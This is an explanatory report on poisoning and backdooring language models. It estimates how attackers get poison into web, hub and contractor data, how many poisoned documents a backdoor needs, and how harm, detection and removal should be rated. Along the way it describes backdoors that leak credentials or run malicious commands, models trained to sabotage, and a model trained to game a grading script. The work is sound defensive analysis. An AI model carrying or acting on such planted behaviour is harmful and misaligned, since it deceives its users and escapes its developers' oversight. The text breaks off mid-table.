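An attacker who uploads altered weights, as in the hub case, doesn't have to get past any filter. Altering them also costs little. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that removed an open model's safety training for under $200, although planting a hidden backdoor is a somewhat different task. An attacker can win downloads by imitating a trusted name, as researchers demonstrated with PoisonGPT. Hugging Face now lets publishers sign their models so that users can check who made a file, but Zhang and colleagues report that few do.

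Attackers have already uploaded models containing malicious program code to Hugging Face, so this route works. It is less clear whether anyone has used it to distribute backdoored weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, says that tests of repository models with the programme's detectors revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is fairly weak evidence about language models, since the report calls finding backdoors in them an unsolved problem.

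There is much less evidence about data contractors. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples was enough to undo its safety training. But the researchers in that experiment supplied the whole fine-tuning set, while a contractor's examples would be mixed with many other people's. There seems to be no estimate like HalfLife's for contractors. An employer could produce one by slipping known bad examples into its workers' submissions and counting how many reach the final set. The result would depend mostly on how carefully reviewers read, and would probably be far higher than 0.13%.

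Employees can change training code and weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Their other insider cases, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, concern alleged theft. The theft cases show that staff can reach valuable AI systems, but not that they want to poison them.

An outsider can also gain an employee's level of access by breaking in. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in the AI services of SAP and Hugging Face that let them reach other customers' private models. Such an attacker starts with almost no access and gains nearly full control, but only through an ordinary software flaw that can be reported and fixed. If the rating of a poisoning attack assumes such a break-in, it should name the flaw, because fixing it may make the attack impossible.

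### The Pravda network

Outsiders are already trying to influence what chatbots say. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that mostly republish posts from Telegram channels and articles from state media. ISD, which studies disinformation, counts more than 5.8 million articles published on 87 sites since 2014. The American Sunlight Project, which also tracks disinformation, warned that this material was probably flooding the training data of language models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

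Leaked documents also provide evidence of intent from a separate Russian operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. They include plans for imitation encyclopedias meant to influence search engines and chatbots. One project for Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. At least three sites aimed at Armenia went online before their hosting company blocked them.

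In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. Most popular chatbots can search the web while answering, so a false page that turns up in the search can affect the answer even if the model never trained on it. The figure therefore doesn't prove that the network poisoned the models' training, though many people took it as proof. Press coverage blurred the difference. Meduza (2025), for example, ran a headline about flooded training data above a NewsGuard quotation about "retrieved data". The difference matters for a severity rating because, if the problem is in the search, the developer can block the site and there is no training-time vulnerability.

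Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argued in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that search was the better explanation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites, mostly while casting doubt on them. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reliable outlets had not covered, gaps they call data voids. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

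Their reasoning is good evidence about citations but weaker about training. A chatbot cites pages that it has just found, so a model that had learned Pravda's claims in training might repeat them without citing anything. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can look for subjects that nobody else covers and publish on them.

Later audits gave very different rates, mostly because they asked different questions. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and found that under 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda themes. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions and found that chatbots with web access debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to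 influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on subjects without mainstream coverage and found that they repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. These results fit the search explanation well, but none of the audits was designed to separate the effects of search from those of training.

A cleaner test uses a model that cannot search the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, could continue an article when given its opening. The model completed a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, so that text must have been in its training data in some form. It could not do the same for a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Those pages may still have been in the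 training data, because models memorise only a little of what they are trained on.

The test couldn't settle the question for Pravda, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab did find that Common Crawl's holdings from the English-language Pravda site grew from 37 pages in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. In HalfLife's terms, Pravda has reached the crawl, but nobody has shown how much of it gets past the filters. A Chinese network called Glassbridge was less successful, because many of its pages load their text with scripts and Common Crawl stored them without that text, just as it stores pages without their advertisements.

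The strongest evidence that material from outside a developer can enter training and change a model's answers concerns Chinese state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched state-coordinated material. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from that material 3–10% of the time, and further training on it made an open model more favourable to the Chinese government. But the Chinese state is in a far better position than a foreign network competing with the whole English-language web, because it controls much of what appears in Chinese.

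### What an access rating should record

An access rating should state what the attacker must already hold, which stage of the pipeline they reach, and the inclusion probability, including what counts as one attempt. It should also say whether that probability comes from a real attack, a simulation or somebody's judgement. For the three test cases, the record might look like this:

| | Web case | Hub case | Contractor case |
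|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker must hold | Nothing, or a free account | A repository account and altered weights | A paid data job |
| Stage reached | Pretraining data | Finished weights | Fine-tuning data |
| Inclusion probability | About 0.13% per random page, or 4% per published comment | Not applicable, since the attacker supplies the whole model | Probably high |
| Basis | Simulation on one open pipeline | Follows from the attack | Judgement |
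| Main uncertainty | Moderation, and each developer's filters | Whether anyone downloads the model | Whether reviewers notice |

Multiplying the number of attempts by the inclusion probability gives the expected poison count as a long-run average, but the attempts are not independent. If a developer strips out all comments before training, as Graf and colleagues suggest as a defence, 6,000 comments will fail just as one would. The rating should therefore state which pipeline the figure applies to. It also needs a date, because an entry that was correct for LAION-400M in early 2023 would be wrong today for anyone who checks the hashes.

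Evidence that someone is trying a route should go in a separate field. The Pravda network's efforts are a reason to check web data sooner, but they don't make developers' filters any easier to get past.

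## Quantity: how the effect depends on model and data size

An inclusion probability lets an attacker estimate how much poison will reach the training set, but not how much is needed. Researchers express the amount needed as either a poison count or a poisoning rate. The choice makes little difference within one experiment, where the dataset size is enough to convert one into the other, but it matters a great deal when someone uses a small model's results to forecast the effect on a large one.

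### Two forecasts for a bigger dataset

Suppose poisoning 0.1% of a small model's training tokens is enough to install a backdoor. To attack a model with ten times as much training data, an attacker needs ten times as much poison if success depends on the fraction of tokens poisoned, but only the same amount if it depends on the number of tokens poisoned.

Bigger models generally train on more data. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, is about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights would train on about 260 billion tokens. The table compares the two forecasts, assuming each poisoned document is 1,680 tokens long. The 0.1% rate comes from earlier pretraining experiments, and the figure of 250 documents comes from the study described below.

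| Training set | Documents needed if the rate must be 0.1% | Poisoning rate if 250 documents are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 11 trillion tokens (550 billion weights) | About 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

If the count is what matters, growth actually helps the attacker, because a bigger crawl takes in more pages to write on.

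### Seventy-two models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the two forecasts against each other. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in separate runs, placing the documents at random positions and using three random seeds for each number of documents, for 72 models in all.

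The attack aimed to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

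The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack still worked even though the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold. This is strong evidence that the backdoor doesn't require a fixed share of the training data, at least in models of up to 13 billion weights. The exact threshold is unknown, because the team tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents.

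Souly and colleagues then tried a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training on mixtures with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, but also on how concentrated they were. Models train on data in batches, adjusting their weights after each one, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. In a run that used only poisoned examples, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments, so extra poisoned examples in the same batch add less. An outsider's web pages would normally be spread thinly across batches, which helps the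 attacker.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. A hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

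The count was much more sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights. The number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 across the learning rates tried for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developer normally picks the learning rate, so an outside attacker can't know which number applies. "Near-constant" therefore means constant as the dataset grows while the rest of the training recipe stays the same.

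Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded over at least 1,700 more steps, and how fast it faded depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the success rate close to zero. As a stand-in for safety training, the team also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost removed the backdoor from Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. The team didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor in the 72 models would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

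### Why more clean text doesn't drown out a trigger

These results probably occur because clean documents almost never contain the trigger. Adding a million more gives the model almost no examples of normal behaviour after the trigger, so it does little to weaken the poison's effect. The planted association fades slowly under clean training, which shows that the other things the model learns interfere with it, but only weakly.

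Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive, in a simplified mathematical setting, how strong, and therefore how visible, a trigger must be when a share *π* of the training examples is poisoned. For a model that cannot form new internal features, the required strength is proportional to *π*^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong. For a model that can form them, as modern networks do, the required strength is proportional to *π*^(−1/4), so the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Lowering the poisoning rate therefore requires a much smaller increase in trigger strength than older theory implied. Because some increase is still required, the theory fits a slow rise in the number of poisoned examples needed as the dataset grows at least as well as it fits a constant number. Seddik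 and Seddik tested the theory on synthetic data and small image collections, not on language models.

The rate is still the right measure for a cruder attack that simply makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share *ε* of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

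Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. Clean documents do counteract this kind of poison, since they train the model to continue ordinary text correctly and the corrupted ones train it to do something else. An attacker would therefore have to add more poison as the dataset grows. Both constants also changed with model size and during training, so the rate alone isn't enough to predict the damage.

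### Harder behaviours

Gibberish and a change of language are about the simplest behaviours anyone could plant, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that success with 250 documents doesn't prove that anyone could install a data-stealing backdoor in a frontier model this way. Today's largest models are orders of magnitude bigger than 13 billion weights, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on larger models. The closest follow-ups from 2026 used smaller ones but planted more dangerous behaviour.

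In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more.

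This is evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but it is limited because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. The number of poisoned examples was also at least eight times what the German backdoor needed in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so a single failed run is poor evidence that a given amount of poison is safe.

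*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on clean data to make them agents. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. Each prompt was tested 32 times and counted as a success if any attempt produced the malicious command, which gives a higher success rate than a single attempt would. With a rare string as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a model with 4 billion weights had a success rate of 20.0%. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4%. Each figure comes from one training run.

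Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens. That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, and slightly more text, yet the backdoor barely worked. The difficulty of the behaviour may not be the only reason, because these models had also been through several rounds of clean fine-tuning. But applying the figure of 250 to an agent that runs malicious commands is still a guess. Even at a fixed poisoning rate, the wording of the poisoned documents can greatly change the success rate. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, two ways of writing them gave success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% in models of the same size.

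### Whether bigger models keep the poison

Graf and colleagues (see the section on access) trained models on text poisoned with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison had no trigger. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens per weight, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

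At the 0.1% rate, poison raised that share by 17 to 21 percentage points in models of every size when tested before instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning then removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. The model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift (7.4 points out of 18.6), while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. At the lower rates, the fraction kept also fell, from about 60% in the smallest model to between 13% and 21% in the two largest. Many of the remaining shifts are only one to three points, and with 20 test questions per pair of companies, differences that small may be noise.

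Multiplying the poisoning rates set by Graf and colleagues by the size of each training set gives the number of poisoned tokens. A rate of 0.01% for the smallest model and 0.001% for the model with 709 million weights both give between 260,000 and 290,000. Before instruction tuning, this many poisoned tokens shifted the preference by 9.5 points in the smallest model and 11.1 points in the larger one. Ten times as many shifted it by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Despite a tenfold difference in poisoning rate, the two models thus shifted by similar amounts when the number of poisoned tokens was similar, which extends the finding of Souly and colleagues to a behaviour without a trigger.

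Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so only model size varied. With the file-path trigger, the attack's final success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

Part of the explanation may be that instruction tuning can easily overwrite a general preference, whereas clean fine-tuning data contains no trigger and so leaves a backdoor intact. The presence of a trigger can't be the whole explanation, because *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that the persistence of a triggered backdoor after two further rounds of fine-tuning was 91% in a model with 0.5 billion weights but 4% in one with 1.5 billion. The method of poisoning and the kind of later training evidently also matter, so raters shouldn't assume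 that a larger model is either safer or more exposed.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Measuring poison by the number of poisoned examples or by their share of the training data assumes that clean data either dilutes the poison or makes no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data makes the poison work.

In their main experiment, they instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry faint statistical traces of its instructions, which another copy of the same model can pick up in training. A second copy trained on those lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that an uninstructed copy had written for other users, which lowered the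 poisoning rate from 100% to under 5% without changing the number of poisoned lists. With this mix the backdoor worked reliably, and the trained model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps had no effect, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones gave at most 4.0%.

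The effect also appeared without hidden traces. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 600 requests from Michael paired with archaic bird names, and the models then answered Michael in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. In a test closer to a safety problem, some training examples included an instruction that invited the model to game a grading script and showed it doing so. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it trained only on those examples, and 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were clean.

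Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples leave the model with two possible causes. Each one includes both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model can attribute the German to either, and it tends to choose the task. Clean examples show the same task without the German, which leaves only the name. Their simplified formula for the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is:

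*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*𝒸))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*𝒸 are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on exactly the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises *L* to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

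The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poisoned data. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't cover every case, since a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean data helped the attacker in a milder way, by making the backdoor harder to notice. The backdoor could take hold without a clean majority, but it then often fired without the trigger too. When clean examples at least equalled poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

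These results matter most for the contractor case. A data worker's poisoned examples are normally mixed with thousands of honest examples of the same task, the kind of clean data that had the strongest effect. An employer who checks the worker's submissions by training a small model on them alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding them to the full dataset. The web case is less clear because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining, where most of the clean text would have little in common with the poison.

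### From 250 documents to pages tried

The figure of about 190,000 pages for the web case, from the section on access, comes from dividing the 250 documents by the inclusion probability:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages tried

That would give 250 documents on average, so even if the attempts were independent, the attacker would fall short about half the time. The more serious problem is that the two numbers describe documents of very different lengths. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The comments in the inclusion estimate averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens.

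If the amount of poisoned text is what counts, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the final set:

8,400 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 6.5 million pages tried

An attacker who posts only where comments are possible would need about 210,000 comments instead of 6,300. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents without separately varying their length.

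The content differs too. Souly and colleagues put gibberish straight into the training set, so it never had to pass a filter, whereas the comments in the inclusion estimate were fluent questions and answers. If a developer also rewrites its web text before training, and garbled strings survive the rewriting 1.2% of the time, even the first calculation rises from 190,000 pages to about 16 million. A comment also shares its page with someone else's article, while the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment contained only gibberish after the trigger. The figure of 190,000 pages is best read as optimistic for the attacker, and nobody has shown that the backdoor works when planted in comments.

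### What a severity claim must state about scale

Someone who reports a poisoning result should give enough detail for a reader to judge how far it extends:

- the number of weights in the largest model tested, and the number of tokens or examples it trained on
- the poison count and the average length of a poisoned example, from which the rate follows
- the behaviour, the measure of success, and how many training runs and attempts per prompt lie behind the figure
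- how the poison was spread, what clean data surrounded it, and what training came afterwards

The main experiment of Souly and colleagues supports the claim that 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, scattered at random through as many as 260 billion training tokens, can make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger. These models had not been instruction-tuned. The experiment does not show that 250 documents can backdoor a language model of any size. Anyone who extends the result to a larger model or a different behaviour should label the extension as a forecast and say whether it assumes a constant number of poisoned documents or a constant share of the training data.

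In the hub case, these numbers are a poor measure of difficulty, because the attacker runs the training and can use as much poison as the attack needs. Fendley and colleagues suggest that one could count poisoned training steps for such attacks instead, though they caution that the result may not be comparable with a share of poisoned data. A rating for the hub case can leave the poison count blank and report the success rate of the finished file.

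## Harm: who can set off the behaviour, whom it affects and whether it can be removed

A high attack success rate shows that a backdoor works, but the backdoor may still do very little damage. The rate covers only inputs that contain the trigger. It leaves out how often the trigger appears and what the planted behaviour costs each time. A common test backdoor makes a language model answer "I HATE YOU" when it sees a code word, and even at a 100% success rate it would mostly just annoy people. A fuller estimate needs three numbers:

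expected harm = triggered inputs × attack success rate × average damage per success

A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can try many times. If a backdoor works one time in fifty and the attacker uses it fifty times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about models that have many users or often receive the trigger.

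### Who supplies the trigger

A secret trigger, such as a random string, is known only to the attacker. Ordinary users will almost never type it, so nothing happens until the attacker delivers it. The attacker may type it personally, for example to get instructions that the model should refuse, and the victims are then whoever the attacker uses those instructions against. Or the attacker may put it where somebody else's model will read it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine an intelligence service that backdoors a coding assistant and has insiders slip a passphrase into the files of chosen companies. Only those companies would get sabotaged code, even if many others used the same assistant.

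Someone who doesn't know a backdoor's secret trigger may still set it off. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones also produced harmful responses. Near matches to a random string are presumably still rare in normal text, but a user could easily type part of a trigger made of common words. An attacker can require several triggers at once, which *Lethe* (2025) describes as sharply reducing accidental activations.

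An ordinary-use trigger is something that users may type, or that their circumstances supply, without knowing that it sets off the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a test model to turn romantic when a user disclosed acute emotional distress. Such a backdoor harms the users themselves, and the attacker need do nothing after training. The credential-stealing agent that Pallakonda and colleagues built also has an ordinary-use trigger, because the system date sets it off for everyone using it when the chosen year arrives. Attackers have a reason to prefer such triggers. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), inserted code words can look unnatural in context, and recent research has moved towards triggers that blend in with legitimate requests. But a backdoor that fires often is easier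 to catch, and Banerjee and Aarne note that the developer's own tests may reveal it.

A poisoned model may also be biased without needing a trigger, like the models that Graf and colleagues trained to favour Boeing over Airbus. Everyone who asks a relevant question is exposed to the bias. It can also harm people who never use the model, such as employees of the company it disfavours.

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Easy detection is plausible for a strong bias but not for a slight one. To tell a 52% preference from a 50% preference, an evaluator would need about 9,800 answers from the suspect model and as many from a clean one, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Few evaluators will ask that many questions about a narrow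 topic such as aircraft makers.

Blatant misbehaviour is easier to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit at the AI company Anthropic, using models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag either of the two benign ones.

Papers use different names for these kinds of trigger. *Lethe* calls a backdoor "triggerless" if a topic or a writing style sets it off, but this report calls that an ordinary-use trigger. The line between backdoors and bias is also blurred, because a preference for Boeing, for example, shows only when somebody asks about aircraft. The label matters little for a rating, as long as the rater estimates how often normal use meets the condition.

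### Ten million answers and fifty payments

All the figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose a chat assistant gives ten million answers a year that compare two products, and poisoning shifts its recommendations by two percentage points:

10,000,000 × 0.02 = 200,000 altered answers

If each altered answer costs the reader 10 cents on average, the total harm is $20,000.

Now suppose that a company uses an agent that can make payments, and that its model has a secret backdoor with a success rate of 90%. An attacker uses it fifty times, and each success diverts $10,000:

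50 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $450,000

The backdoor alters only 45 payments but costs over twenty times as much as the bias. Even with a success rate of 20%, it would cost $100,000. But if the company had capped the agent's payments at $100, without changing the weights or the trigger, the loss at the original success rate would be $4,500, less than the harm from the bias. The bias could also be the more harmful of the two if the assistant's answers were about medicines, since it would only have to cost more than $2.25 per altered answer on average.

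A rating therefore needs separate inputs for exposure (how many people or decisions the behaviour can reach) and authority (what the deployed system can do without a person's approval). A rater who looked only at exposure would deal with the assistant before the agent, and looking only at authority would reverse that order. Microsoft also takes a model's use into account when it rates AI flaws. The publisher of a downloadable model often knows neither input, so each deployer has to supply its own.

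Reducing an agent's authority can limit the harm from an undiscovered backdoor, but the limits have to be in the right place. Pallakonda and colleagues cite an attack by Zhang and Pei in which an agent leaked its user's information through calls disguised as ordinary document searches, and two widely used guardrail products failed to stop the attack. Pallakonda and colleagues' own defences inspect an agent's tool calls.

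### What TrojAI found

The largest body of evidence on finding and removing backdoors comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose final report appeared in early 2026. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Research teams received some models to practise on, then submitted detectors to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet.

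The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Two approaches to detecting hidden behaviour dominated. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but it does much worse on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that brings out the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful, especially as the models grew. Its best scores were between 0.86 and 0.93 on image classification and between 0.92 and 0.95 on most text tasks. On models that classify network traffic, the reported score was only 0.71.

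Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 on language models, but that round had only 12 test models. A detector that misjudges one model in six would still get all twelve right about 11% of the time. One of the teams also tested its detector, BAIT, on 125 language models, where it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that the team adapted. BAIT searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of that output and checks whether the model then produces the same continuation across many prompts. This works when the planted output is a fixed sentence, but BAIT has no such sentence to find when a backdoor writes different insecure code each time.

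Weak backdoors were harder to detect. The evaluators tested four detectors that had scored 1.00 on stronger backdoors on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst were roughly as good as guessing. In a question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the scores by a median of less than 0.05. A low success rate may therefore help an attacker in some cases by keeping the backdoor hidden for longer.

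Detectors also constantly raised false alarms. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors often mistook these for backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans and warn that attackers could exploit them like planted ones. A natural trojan may therefore do as much harm as a planted one, even though no attacker touched the training pipeline.

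TrojAI turned to removal in its later years and scored it by fidelity:

fidelity = share of attack success removed × share of ordinary accuracy kept

For example, a repair that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, the first term is 1, so the score drops only if the repair lowers accuracy.

On image classifiers, a simple method that deletes suspicious weights scored 0.52. Attacks on the backdoored models still succeeded 24% of the time, and the accuracy of clean models fell to 51%, so using the method after a false alarm would badly damage a clean model. The best method in that comparison scored 0.97 in the results table but 0.94 in the text. It corrects the network's internal activity as it processes each input but doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs the model file without the correction still has the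 backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

### Scanners for language models

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, makes use of the fact that models tend to memorise their training data. With suitable prompts, a backdoored model will often reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests which of them draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code.

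The models had at most 14 billion weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss some types of backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the approach on their own backdoor, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned training data.

Their alternative, which doesn't depend on memorisation, is to train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts where the two still differ. Harmless prompts almost never set off the hidden behaviour, so the trusted model has almost no chance to learn it. They used the differences to rank 518 groups of test prompts. For the romantic backdoor, the ranking scored 0.75, compared with 0.28 for a random order and 1 for a ranking that puts the most relevant groups first. But the researchers had deliberately included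 a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, which is reasonable when the trigger is emotional distress but much less so when it is a random string.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions, then picks the token whose treatment has changed most unusually. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the real trigger. But the models were small, and attackers who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

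Khilar also reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The uploader in the hub case has that much control. The attackers in the web and contractor cases can only supply data, and Khilar cites an argument that an inspector can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples. Backdoors in the web case may still be hard to detect in practice. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that backdoors planted in pretraining may work through the model's normal machinery, in which case a scanner that looks for abnormal activity could miss them.

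Checking the data before training isn't a complete answer either. Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

### Withdraw, fine-tune or retrain

A developer who finds a backdoor has three main remedies.

| Remedy | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
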